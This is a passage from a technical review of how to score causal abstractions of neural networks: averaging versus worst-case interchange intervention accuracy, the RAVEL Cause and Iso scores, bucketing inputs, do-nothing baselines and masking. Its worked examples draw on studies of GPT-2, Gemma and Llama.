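where $e_T(\rho, i)$ is the error for environment $\rho$ and intervention $i$, $q$ is a distribution over interventions, and $B_\varepsilon$ contains every environment within a distance ε of the observed data. With a radius ε of 0, this is an ordinary fit to the data. A larger radius guards against bigger shifts but makes the fit more conservative. Felekis and colleagues average over interventions for practical reasons, to keep the computation manageable.

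They tested the learned maps on data with added noise and on data that violated the method's assumptions. The table gives mean errors (lower is better) for an ordinary fit and two versions of DiRoCA, one with a radius set by a theoretical formula and one with the radius that performed best.

| Test | Ordinary fit | DiRoCA, radius from theory | DiRoCA, best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery manufacturing, noise on all samples | 320.2 | 297.2 | 268.4 |
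| Colored images of digits, noise on all samples | 22,200.7 | 215.0 | 48.2 |
| Linear lung cancer simulation, some interventions mismatched | 305.5 | 459.1 | 304.1 |
| Linear lung cancer simulation, test data from nonlinear equations | 338.7 | 500.1 | 327.4 |

On the images, the robust maps do better by a factor of 100 or more, and the best competing method, at 470.7, also does much worse than they do. The improvement on the battery data is weak evidence because the results vary so much between runs, with standard deviations of about 140 to 170. In both lung cancer tests, the error was almost 50% higher with the radius from theory than with an ordinary fit, and even the best radius reduced it only slightly. The ordinary fit also did slightly better on clean data in the linear simulations, which Felekis and colleagues describe as a tradeoff for robustness. In a nonlinear version of the lung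 cancer simulation, DiRoCA did better even without noise.

These scores are averages over environments and interventions, so the experiments show that training for the worst case can improve average performance on shifted data. The training protects only against changes in the environment. It still averages over interventions, so a map that handles one high-level variable badly can do well if it handles the others well enough. Preventing this would require taking a maximum over interventions too.

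### Why the maximum needs groups

Most of these errors come in degrees, but IIA scores each swap as either right or wrong, so the largest error is 1 if any swap fails. In the hierarchical equality task, a network that fails one of the 531,441 two-source interventions would get the same worst-case score as a network that fails them all. The worst case over individual swaps therefore shows only whether the abstraction is exact.

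To get a graded score, the researcher has to average within groups of swaps and report the lowest group average. Definition 4.4 has this form, with one group for each intervention and an average over the inputs in each group. For scores of 0 and 1, the version with a threshold gives the same result, since the expected error is the probability of an error. But there are several ways to form the groups, and they give the following results in the running example, the network that computes (A and B) or C and has working sites only for C.

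| What defines a group | Number of groups | Worst group | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variable, swapped alone | 3 | A, or B | 87.5% |
| The set of variables | 7 | AB, or ABC | 81.25% |
| The set of variables and their new values | 26 | A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 | 25% |
| The variables, their new values and the base | 208 | any failed swap | 0% |

The 25% comes from setting A and B to 1 and C to 0. The high-level model then predicts 1 for every base. In the network, only the change to C takes effect, so the output is 1 only if A and B are both 1 in the base, which is true of a quarter of bases.

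Splitting groups further never raises the lowest score, because a group's average lies between the averages of its parts. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the groups, just as an average means little without its distribution. Taking the minimum also does not correct the individual scores. With one group per variable, the running example still gets 87.5%, although the sites for A and B have no effect.

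### Between the average and the minimum

Suppose a high-level model has three variables that score 1, 1 and 0.2. The mean is 0.73, which looks high for a model with one very poor variable. The minimum is 0.2, but it would also be 0.2 if all three variables scored 0.2, so it doesn't reflect the two that fit well. Several rules give scores between the mean and the minimum.

A weighted maximum multiplies each error by a measure of its importance before taking the largest. Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, while learning an abstraction for a model of smoking, cancer and fatigue. They put 80% of the weight on the effect of smoking on cancer. The error for that effect fell from 0.28 to 0.25, while one of the other two errors fell from 0.28 to 0.27 and the other stayed at 0.15. Over ten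 runs, the standard deviation of the smoking-cancer error was 0.07 without the weights and 0.05 with them, so the benefit was small at best.

A *lower-tail average* is the mean of the worst part of the scores. For 1, 1 and 0.2, the worst third gives 0.2, the worst two thirds give 0.6, and the whole set gives the ordinary mean. The worst half contains all of the 0.2 and half of one of the perfect scores, which makes 0.47. This is also the lowest average that anyone could get by reweighting the variables without more than doubling the weight of any of them. The weights would be 2/3 for the poor variable and 1/3 for the other two together:

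$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = 0.47.$$

The average of the worst fraction $q$ of the scores is at least as bad as the average under any reweighting that multiplies no weight by more than $1/q$. Like the radius in DiRoCA, $q$ sets how far the distribution may move from the stated one.

*Power means* use all the scores but give low ones more influence. For $k$ positive scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, the power mean with exponent $p$ is

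$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, the $k$-th root of the product of the scores. An exponent of −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

| Rule | Calculation for 1, 1 and 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
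| Arithmetic mean | (1 + 1 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.73 |
| Geometric mean | cube root of 1 × 1 × 0.2 | 0.58 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1 + 1 + 5) | 0.43 |
| Minimum | lowest of the three | 0.2 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the high-level model would pass under the arithmetic and geometric means and fail under the other two rules. Nothing in the mathematics favors one exponent over another, so a researcher who uses a power mean has to justify the choice of $p$, just as they would have to justify a distribution or a cutoff.

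A single poor variable also lowers a power mean less as the number of variables grows. With nine perfect variables and one at 0.2, the arithmetic mean is 0.92, the geometric mean 0.85 and the harmonic mean 0.71. The average of the worst third rises as well, from 0.2 to 0.76, because it now includes perfect scores. The minimum is still 0.2, and so is the average of the worst tenth, which contains only the poor variable.

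## The case for keeping the scores separate

If the combined score is the minimum of the separate scores, a value of 0.2 shows that some variable fits badly, but not which one. The separate scores identify the variable, which a researcher needs to know to repair the high-level model. Some researchers therefore prefer not to combine the scores. They treat a model with three variables as three claims about the network, and think evidence for one doesn't support the others.

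In the running example, the high-level model is right only if the network keeps A at one site, B at another and C at a third. A single failure also breaks the interchange abstraction of Lorenz and Tull. The natural way to relax this standard is to require every variable's score to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the model fails because A and B score 87.5% each, even though C scores 100% and the pooled score is 91.7%. The researcher can keep the site for C and look for better sites for A and B.

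If every variable has the same threshold, the verdict is the same as for a threshold on the minimum score. But researchers can also set a higher threshold for a variable that matters more, and they still have every variable's score. Passing is necessary for accepting the model, but it doesn't prove the model correct. *PLOT* warns that a high IIA supports a proposed site only on the pairs tested and doesn't establish an exact abstraction.

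### RAVEL's two requirements

A claim about a single variable can also have several parts. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each kind of entity has four to six attributes, such as a city's continent and language, and the task is to find a separate site in a language model for each attribute.

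A site for "continent" has to meet two requirements. If the prompt asks which continent Paris is in, swapping in the site's value from a sentence about Tokyo should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". If the prompt asks what people in Paris speak, the same swap should leave the answer as "French". The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The *Iso* score, short for isolation, is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. Huang and colleagues then combine the two:

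$$\mathrm{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mathrm{Cause} + \mathrm{Iso}).$$

They average this score over the attributes of each kind of entity, and then over the five kinds.

A site with no effect fails almost every Cause test and passes almost every Iso test, so the average of its two scores is about 50%. The exact figure varies a little because the language model makes some mistakes and two cities can share a continent. On Llama 2 7B, with entities that were not in the methods' training data, the best method averaged 60.1%. Two others, at 48.6% and 48.8%, did about as well as a site with no effect. Swapping the whole activation vector (40.5%) and a method based on principal components (39.5%) did worse.

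Opposite failures can also produce similar averages. The table includes results from Huang and colleagues and from *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024), which tested only the country and continent of cities. Multi-task alignment search is a version of distributed alignment search that trains on both requirements.

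| Target attribute | Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb's third-person singular | Alignment search | 85.8 | 13.6 | 49.7 |
| Verb's third-person singular | Multi-task alignment search | 2.5 | 85.4 | 44.0 |
| Laureate's birth year | Selected neurons | 0.3 | 98.6 | 49.5 |
| City's country | Selected neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| City's country | Alignment search | 94 | 93 | 94 |

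In the first row, the swap usually changes the target but almost always changes other facts about the verb too. In the second, it hardly ever changes the target. The averages are only six points apart, and a researcher can't tell from either one what to fix. In the fourth row, the average is 71% even though the swap usually gets the continent wrong. Those neurons would pass a 70% cutoff on the average but fail if each requirement had to reach 70%. Chaudhary and Geiger also plotted the score of an empty intervention, so readers can see how much each method improves on making no change.

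Researchers still use the average. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) used it to compare methods in *HyperDAS*, and *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, has a score of the same form. (A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once.) The half-and-half mix of prompts in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has an effect similar to averaging. When they swapped the whole activation vector, the scores averaged between 45% and 53%, about what they would have got without intervening.

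Separate scores can also help show which attributes a network stores together. Huang and colleagues found that a city's country and language were hard to separate, as were its latitude and longitude, with all five supervised methods they tried. The methods have different training objectives, so the language model probably stores these attributes together. If so, a high-level model that treats them as independent variables is wrong, and a better search for sites wouldn't help.

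### Pairs of inputs that pass for every variable

The scores so far are separate for each variable, but each is still an average over inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, by Li, Tan and colleagues, contains a method for finding the inputs on which a high-level model holds. Two inputs are *interchange-consistent* if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable. With three variables, all six swaps must succeed.

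This is much stricter than an average. The eight inputs in the running example form 28 pairs. Although 91.7% of the single-variable swaps succeed, only 17 of the pairs (61%) are interchange-consistent.

The next step is to draw an *interchangeability graph*, which has a node for each input and a line between every two inputs that are interchange-consistent. A clique is a set of inputs with a line between every two members, and within it the high-level model makes no wrong predictions for single-variable swaps. Finding the largest clique is computationally hard in general, and a few failed pairs can keep an otherwise consistent set from being a clique. Li and colleagues therefore look for near-cliques, in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. A set of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so up to 99 of them may fail.

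Their search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines. It keeps adding whichever input leaves the set most densely connected, and stops when any addition would push the density below 98%. The largest set found becomes a "bucket". The search can then repeat on the remaining inputs, and any left at the end go into a last bucket of poorly explained inputs.

A bucket could be an accident of the sample, so the last step is to train a classifier to predict which bucket an unseen input belongs to. The classifier can use human-labeled properties or features from a sparse autoencoder. If the classifier succeeds, the boundary between buckets holds beyond the sampled inputs, and the properties or features it relies on help describe that boundary.

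A bucket, even a perfect one, supports a claim about a variable only if some swaps of that variable inside it should change the output. In the running example, the largest clique contains the four inputs with C = 1 and the input where all three bits are 0. Changing A or B alone never changes the output on these five inputs, so swaps of A and B agree with the high-level model even though their sites have no effect. More generally, if a site has no effect, any inputs that share the variable's value will form a clique.

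### Three experiments with buckets

In the first experiment, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to read six symbols and compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, the same formula as in the running example. Each of the three bits records whether two particular symbols match or differ. They deliberately began with a high-level model with only one variable, the final answer. Using alignment search, they found a site for this variable partway through the network, with an IIA of about 0.78.

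The inputs fell into two buckets. In the first, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the answer was o₃. In the second, "o₁ and o₂" was true, so the answer was always "true". This suggests that the site holds o₃ rather than the answer. The measured score supports this because it is close to the IIA expected of a site that held only o₃. Such a site would give a wrong result when "o₁ and o₂" differs between base and source (probability 3/8) and the source's o₃ is false (probability 1/2), so its IIA would be 1 − 3/16, or 81%. The second bucket is weak evidence because no swap inside it should change the output, but the first contains both answers, so swaps inside it can.

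Li and colleagues then added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable of its own. It aligned almost perfectly at one site and only partly at an earlier one. Bucketing the earlier site separated the inputs by o₁, which gave them the next variable. They ended with the full hierarchy, in which the network combines o₁ and o₂ before bringing in o₃, and which could not be inferred from the original score of 0.78. They take this as evidence against another formula with the same outputs, (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃).

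The second experiment tested how Gemma-2-2B looks up a name. Each prompt lists ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled the cup. The high-level model has one variable, the position of the relevant statement in the list. Across 512 prompts that the language model answered correctly, only 24% of the pairs were interchange-consistent. Most prompts in the good bucket were about the first three statements or the last one, while most in the other bucket were about the six in between.

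A classifier that used only the position selected a set of unseen prompts with an IIA of 90% and a density of 81%. With features from a sparse autoencoder, these rose to 98% and 97%. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had already found the weakness at the middle positions by plotting accuracy for each position. Bucketing found the same weakness using only the pattern of failed swaps. The good bucket is informative here because it covers four positions, and a swap between two of them should change the answer.

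In the third experiment, Li and colleagues used RAVEL's cities and ran multi-task alignment search on Llama-3.1-8B for a site that held a city's language separately from its country, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. On held-out data the IIA was 14.3%, and about 10% of the pairs were interchange-consistent. But two clusters, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each had an IIA of about 98%.

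Those high figures are weak evidence for the site, because swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, and a site with no effect would score just as well. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the training isolated the language only by "collapsing the target representation". The experiment helps diagnose a failed alignment, but it doesn't show that the site represents English and Spanish correctly.

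Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested "mostly single-variable hypotheses". The method requires every variable to pass, but with one variable this only means that the swap must succeed in both directions, so the experiments provide little evidence about how the method works for larger models. Li and colleagues expect that interacting variables and accumulating errors could make large buckets hard to find. For example, if each swap succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a pair passes 90% of the time with one variable, 74% with three and 36% with ten.

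### Different models for different inputs

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* develops the idea that when a high-level model works on only some inputs, a different one may work on the rest. In it, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger ask how to interpret a model for which 70% of swaps succeed, since it could be mostly right or completely misleading. Earlier researchers had looked for the largest set of inputs on which a model was perfect, but a single failed swap disqualified a set.

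Pîslar and colleagues instead divide the inputs among several high-level models. For a network that adds x, y and z, one model might add x and y first when x is small, and another might add y and z first when x is larger. The combined model contains the variables of both, but each input activates only one model's variables, and the others take a null value. Inputs that no model explains are assigned to a trivial model that computes the answer in one step. It is always accurate because it doesn't specify how the network reaches the answer.

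Each combined model gets two scores. Its *faithfulness* is its IIA, and its *strength* is the share of inputs that it explains without the trivial model. A researcher can raise faithfulness by giving more inputs to the trivial model, but this lowers strength. Pîslar and colleagues therefore fix a faithfulness threshold and look for the strongest combination that reaches it. For each candidate model, a greedy search finds a large set of inputs on which the average success of swaps stays above the threshold. The search assigns the largest of these sets to its model, then repeats on the remaining inputs. If swaps between two inputs succeed in only one direction, the pair counts as half a success, whereas the bucketing method would count it as a failure.

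One experiment used GPT-2 small, trained on two tasks. In the first, it added three numbers between 1 and 10. The early layers kept the three numbers separate and the last layer held only their sum, but in the layers between, no causal model with a partial sum fitted every input. At layer 7, combined causal models explained more inputs than single ones when the required faithfulness was 90% or more, but not when it was 80%.

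The second task was to evaluate 64 logical expressions with two truth values. At layer 10 and 100% faithfulness, single models explained at most half of the inputs, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. Two sites with no effect could also reach 75%, because the first would be perfect on the 32 inputs where its variable is true and the second could cover half of the rest. Two such sites could not reach 88%. All the candidates also reached 80% faithfulness on the full set of inputs, slightly above the roughly 75% for a site with no effect, so the sites did carry some information.

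Each candidate had only one intermediate variable, so these experiments, like those on bucketing, don't show how well the approach handles several variables at once.

### Choosing between profiles

An average ranks candidates, which profiles are often criticized for not doing, but it assumes that a point on one variable is worth a point on another. Mueller and colleagues' results on grade-school science questions, where the variables are again the position and letter of the right answer, show the effect of this assumption. At the best layers of Gemma-2 2B, alignment search scored 88 for the position and 94 for the letter, while selected neurons scored 80 and 99. Alignment search has the higher average, 91 against 89.5, because its 8-point lead on the position is larger than its 5-point deficit on the letter.

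A threshold on each score also gives a decision, without that assumption. If both variables must reach 85, the sites from alignment search pass and the selected neurons fail. At 75, both candidates pass. At 95, neither does, and a researcher would need to find better sites or change the high-level model. A researcher choosing among several acceptable candidates can still use an average as a tiebreaker, since every variable has already passed. Researchers can also rank models by strength, which is how many inputs each model explains at a required level of faithfulness.

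The verdict depends on the threshold, which the profile does not determine. Researchers can at least choose it before seeing the results and justify it for each variable by asking how many wrong predictions about that variable they could accept. But a threshold that sounds demanding may be easy to meet. At 85%, all three variables in the running example would pass, including the two whose sites do nothing.

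## Can strong variables hide an unsupported one?

The running example is a case of *masking*, in which a high combined score hides a variable that has no support in the network. Masking has three causes here. C's perfect score raises the average, most swaps of A or B are idle tests that even a useless site passes, and C's success raises the scores of joint swaps that include it. Averaging the scores, taking the worst one and keeping them separate differ in how much they let C compensate for A and B, but idle tests affect all three methods.

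### Compensation

The average of the three single-variable scores is 91.7%, only 4.2 points above the scores for A and B, so compensation is a small part of the masking in this example. Compensation has a larger effect when there are more well-supported variables. One variable's low score can't reduce a weighted average by more than that variable's weight. With a cutoff of 90%, a high-level model can pass with a completely unsupported variable if that variable's weight is below 10%. With equal weights, this requires at least eleven variables.

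The minimum and the separate scores avoid the problem, while power means and lower-tail averages only reduce it.

If a paper reports only a pooled score, readers can't tell whether a strong variable is hiding a weak one. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies within a stated range. One of their high-level models has two variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. They reported a single IIA for the pair, which reached 0.86 at the best site. If they swapped the two variables equally often, each could have scored 0.86, or one could have scored 1.00 and the other 0.72. A model with only the lower-limit variable reached 0.90, but none of their models has only the upper-limit variable.

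### Idle tests

In the running example, only 8 of the 64 pairs of base and source are output-changing for A, and a site that has no effect on the output passes the other 56. This inflates the score for A before anyone combines it with the others, so taking the worst case doesn't help.

One remedy is to compare each score with its *do-nothing baseline*, the IIA that a site would get if swapping it never changed the network's output. If the network answers ordinary inputs correctly, this is the share of interventions for which the high-level model predicts no change. The *baseline-corrected score* is

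$$\frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

It is 0 for a site that does nothing and 1 for a perfect site. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for chance in the same way.

Replacing C changes the predicted output if "A and B" is false, which has probability 3/4, and the source has the opposite value of C, which has probability 1/2. The baseline is therefore 1 − 3/8 = 62.5%. For A and C together, the result depends on B. If B is 0, the output is just C, and it changes half the time. If B is 1, the old output is "A or C" and the new one is "A′ or C′". Each is 1 with probability 3/4, so they differ with probability 3/8. Averaging the two cases gives a 7/16 probability of change and a baseline of 56.25%. Replacing all three variables makes the old and new outputs independent, and each is 1 with probability 5/8. They differ with probability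 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 15/32, which gives a baseline of 53.1%.

| Sites swapped | IIA | Do-nothing baseline | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| B | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| C | 100% | 62.5% | 1 |
| A, B | 81.25% | 81.25% | 0 |
| A, C | 87.5% | 56.25% | 0.71 |
| B, C | 87.5% | 56.25% | 0.71 |
| A, B, C | 81.25% | 53.1% | 0.60 |

After the correction, A and B fail any positive cutoff, and the minimum over the three single variables is 0. Their average is 0.33.

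The researcher has to correct each variable's score for its baseline before combining the scores. Averaging first gives an IIA of 91.7% and a baseline of 79.2%, which produce a corrected score of 0.60 instead of 0.33. Averaging first also weights each variable by how often it changes the output, so C, with 24 of the 40 output-changing interventions, gets 60% of the weight.

However, correcting the scores before averaging them still lets strong variables compensate for an unsupported one. If nine of ten variables have perfect sites and the tenth has a site that does nothing, the average corrected score is 0.9.

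### Baselines in practice

Wu and colleagues estimated a baseline by replacing the directions they had learned for each variable with random ones and measuring the IIA again. This serves the same purpose as a do-nothing baseline, though not exactly equivalent, because random directions may carry a little of the variable. The baseline was about 0.50 for the models with the price limits and about 0.60 for two rival models, one with a variable for the midpoint of the range and the other with a variable for the whole range. They attribute the higher figure to how often the intervention flips the correct answer. The last column of the table applies the correction to their best scores.

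| High-level model | Best IIA | Approximate baseline | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lower and upper limits | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Range as a whole | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Most of the raw score of 0.72 for the model with the whole range comes from the baseline, so the score doesn't show partial support by itself. Adjusting for the baseline widens the gap between that model and the one with both limits from 14 points to 42.

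The top of the scale may need adjusting too. Alpaca answers only 85% of these questions correctly, so a high-level model that always gives the right answer will seldom reach an IIA of 1. *Look Before You Leap* (2023), which studies how language models retrieve information from a text, treats the network's accuracy as a natural upper bound and normalizes IIA accordingly. IIA can exceed this bound, as the lower-limit model's 0.90 does, because a swap can sometimes put a network into a state from which it answers better. Mueller and colleagues adjust both ends of the scale in the half of their benchmark that tests circuits, which are subsets of a network's components. They set 0 to the performance with every component overwritten and 1 to the performance of the intact network.

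An intervention can also score well in trivial ways other than doing nothing. When Wu and colleagues ran their search on an untrained network, they found sites with an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the more common answer (66%). Some of these sites pushed the network toward "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. All of them failed when the researchers changed the prompts.

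In the running example, a swap that always forced the output to 1 would score 62.5% for every set of variables. Doing nothing would score higher than that for A or B, the same for C, and lower for any joint swap that includes C. If we correct each score by the higher of these two baselines, the score for A and C together falls from 0.71 to 0.67, and the score for all three variables falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

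### Joint swaps that include a working site

Even so, a corrected score of 0.67 or 0.71 for A and C together looks like decent support for the pair, even though A's site does nothing. The score comes entirely from C's site, because swapping C usually gives the right output whether or not A changes too. The correction leaves in C's contribution because the do-nothing baseline is calculated as if C's site were useless as well.

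To find out what A's site contributes, the researcher needs a baseline in which C's site works and A's doesn't. That baseline is 87.5%, the same as the IIA for the pair, so the corrected score is 0.

This also happens in a trained network. In the *Bucketing the Good Apples* experiment on (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, the site that apparently held only o₃ scored about 0.78 for the final answer, which corresponds to swapping A, B and C together in the running example. Correcting for that swap's baseline of 53.1% gives a score of 0.53, but a reader still can't tell from it that two of the three inputs are missing.

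The problem is most severe when one variable feeds into another. Suppose the high-level model computes o₄ as "o₁ and o₂" and uses o₁ for nothing else. Once a joint swap has set o₄, the value of o₁ can't affect the predicted output, so the pair gets a perfect score if the site for o₄ works, no matter what the site for o₁ holds. *Look Before You Leap* notes that in its own high-level model, swapping a late variable "screens off" the effect of swapping an earlier one.

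### Counting only output-changing interventions

A simpler way to deal with idle tests is to leave them out. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only from pairs for which the high-level model predicted a changed output. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) tests only pairs of inputs for which the predicted output differs from the original one, and scores how often the network's answer changes to the predicted one. A site that has no effect on the output scores 0 under either method.

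In the running example, A and B score 0% and C scores 100%. The average is 33% if each variable counts equally and 60% if the 40 interventions are pooled. Averaging the corrected scores also gives 33%, and pooling before correcting also gives 60%, because no single-variable swap in this network changes the output when it shouldn't.

Geiger and colleagues applied a similar restriction when they looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded. They accepted a set only if it contained at least one pair of inputs for which the swap changed the output. They tested each variable in a separate high-level model. If one model contains several variables, the set needs such a pair for each variable.

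A score based only on output-changing interventions cannot detect a site that also changes the output when it shouldn't. With two possible outputs, a swap that always flipped the output would score 100%. More realistically, a site might hold the network's entire state, so that swapping it produces the source's answer. If we align C with this site, C gets 21 of the 24 output-changing interventions right (87.5%), but only 31 (77.5%) of the 40 *output-preserving interventions*, for which the high-level model predicts no change.

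The corrected score takes both into account. Let $b$ be the do-nothing baseline, $a_c$ the accuracy on output-changing interventions, and $a_p$ the accuracy on output-preserving ones. Then

$$\text{corrected score} = a_c - \frac{b}{1-b}\,(1 - a_p).$$

For C and the whole-state site, the corrected score is 0.875 − 1.67 × 0.225 = 0.5. If we align A with the same site, $b/(1-b)$ is 7, because output-preserving interventions outnumber output-changing ones by seven to one. Interventions at the site give the right output in 62.5% of the output-changing cases and 55.4% of the others, so the corrected score is −2.5, far worse than that of a site with no effect. A researcher who looked only at the 62.5% would prefer the whole-state site to one with no effect.

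This weakness is less serious when there are many possible outputs. In the addition example from the first section, a site that carried too much would produce 15 instead of the predicted 12, so an intervention that changes the output can reveal the problem. The study of in-context learning has a similar safeguard, because its prediction combines the answer to the source question with the label words from the base prompt.

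Some errors appear only on output-preserving interventions. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built small systems with planted faults, including two that mirror each other:

- In one system, an input x determines both m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2, and m has no effect on y. The high-level model wrongly claims that y depends on m. If we swap in the m from x = 3 while the base is x = 1, the model predicts that y will change from 5 to 11, but it stays at 5.
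- In the other, y really does depend on m, and the high-level model wrongly claims that it depends only on x. The same swap should leave y at 5, but it becomes 11.

In the second case, no swap of m is output-changing, so a researcher who tests only output-changing swaps will miss the fault. In the experiments, IIA caught the first fault but missed the second. The definition of IIA allows it to catch both, so the miss probably reflects the implementation.

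They also planted faults outside the aligned sites. In one system, y is 1 if m is 1 or if exactly one of two other variables is 1, but the high-level model assumes that those two are irrelevant. Only the metrics that included disturbing those two variables detected the fault. These tests are also all output-preserving, since the high-level model predicts that the output won't change. They would help in the running example. If the three sites lie in one layer, replacing everything else in that layer with values from a source would change the output 3 times out of 16, because parts of the layer outside the alignment also carry A and B.

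### When errors cancel

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* contains the clearest demonstrations of a false hypothesis passing an averaged test. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a network by replacing activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network's average loss (how far its answers are from the correct ones) should stay the same. The post applies the method to small artificial systems whose workings are known, with 10,000 random replacements in each test.

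In the first demonstration, each input is a pair of bits, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The system returns the first bit and ignores the second, but the hypothesis is that it returns the second. Under this hypothesis the first bit doesn't matter, so the test replaces it at random, which makes the system's output random too. Before the replacement, the system is wrong on two of the four inputs. Afterward, it is wrong half the time on every input, so the loss rises on two inputs and falls on the other two, and the average is unchanged.

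In the second, the system must add a list of numbers ending in −1 or 1, and its answer is always 2 too high. The hypothesis is that it ignores the last number. Replacing that number at random leaves the error at 2 in half the cases, reduces it to 0 in a quarter, and raises it to 4 in a quarter, so the average error is still 2.

| Average absolute error | Two bits | Sum with an offset |
|---|---|---|
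| Original system | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| After replacements allowed by the false hypothesis | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Random labels | 0.50 | 6.0 |

The 0.01 difference in the first column is probably sampling noise. Both false hypotheses appear to explain the system's performance completely.

This kind of cancellation can only happen in a system that makes mistakes, since replacements can't improve an answer that is already right. In another experiment from the post, the system added four digits correctly, and the loss separated good hypotheses from bad ones. Of the 24 possible orders of addition, those equivalent to the true one had a loss of about 0, and the loss was higher for orders further from it.

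IIA is less vulnerable, because it compares the network's output with the high-level model's prediction on every run. Each failure lowers the score, and other runs can't offset it because they can at best match their predictions. In both demonstrations, the replacements change the system's output half the time, which a direct comparison of outputs would show. The results are therefore strong evidence against averaging signed changes in performance, but weaker evidence against averaging IIA.

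The post recommends looking at the loss on individual inputs. A commenter suggested choosing the allowed replacements that make the hypothesis look worst. Those replying for the post agreed that this maximum would avoid cancellation in these examples, but they expected it to be less smooth and to reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

### Evidence from trained networks

There is little direct evidence of masking in trained networks. Many studies test one variable at a time, and those that pool several variables often don't publish the separate scores that would reveal masking. The available results show only that variables in the same high-level model can have very different scores.

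*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests GPT-2 on sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, and end where the other person's name should come. The high-level model has an output variable, aligned with components that copy a name into the answer, and an intermediate variable, aligned with components that suppress the repeated name. The output variable scored 0.995 in a specially trained circuit, 0.985 in a circuit without this training, and 0.995 in the unmodified network. The intermediate variable's scores differed more across the three. Averaging the two variables' scores would roughly halve any difference that appeared only in the intermediate one.

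The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues contains a larger gap. On the multiple-choice task, features from a sparse autoencoder in Llama-3.1 8B scored 99 for the letter of the right answer and 65 for its position, each at its best layer. The average of 82 would hide the weak position result. The correction widens the gap. One of the three types of source changes only the letters, so swapping in its position should leave the output unchanged. If the three types count equally, a site with no effect would score about 33 for the position and close to 0 for the letter. The corrected scores are then about 0.48 for the position and 0.99 for the letter.

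Even 0.48 is partial support, so this isn't a case of a useless site going unnoticed. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive ways of choosing sources can "undersample or exclude crucial settings", which is how idle tests dominate a score.

### Variables that rarely matter

People who favor averaging can accept these calculations and still object to the correction. They can argue that A affects the output in only one swap out of eight, so giving it the same weight as C exaggerates the harm of being wrong about it. A participant in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* similarly argues that the goal is sometimes to explain a network's average performance, and that an explanation then shouldn't be penalized for leaving out random interference, or a heuristic that fires on some inputs without affecting that average.

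This is a good reply if the user will apply the high-level model to the same mix of inputs and interventions and cares only about the number of wrong predictions. An IIA of 91.7% then means about 83 errors in a thousand single-variable swaps, and it doesn't matter that all of them involve A or B. The corrected scores would still help this user, because they show that the sites for A and B do nothing, and a model revised to reflect this would predict every single-variable swap correctly.

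The reply doesn't hold for an engineer who wants to change the network's behavior. The engineer swaps A only when the high-level model predicts that the swap will change the output, and all of those interventions fail. The reply also doesn't hold for a researcher who wants to know whether the network stores A at the proposed site, because the answer doesn't depend on how often A affects the output.

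A variable's importance can also change with the inputs. If B is always 1 and C is always 0, A alone determines the answer, and the IIA of its useless site falls from 87.5% to 50%. Another participant in the same discussion suggests that in real networks, a heuristic that contributes little on one set of inputs may be crucial on another, and leftover memorization that is harmless on the first set may ruin performance on the second.

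## Must variables be swapped together?

In the running example, swapping A and B together gave a lower score than swapping either alone. But after correction for the baseline, it was already clear from the single swaps that both sites have no effect. Joint swaps are worth running only if they can reveal faults that single swaps miss.

### A fault that single swaps miss

Beckers and colleagues argue that two causal models may differ only when somebody sets several variables at once, because variables sometimes act together. Their measures of error therefore allow interventions on any set of variables. They compare these measures with the structural intervention distance, an earlier measure proposed by Peters and Bühlmann. That distance counts the pairs of variables (X, Y) for which intervening on X leads to a different distribution of Y in the two models, so it covers only interventions on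 one variable at a time.

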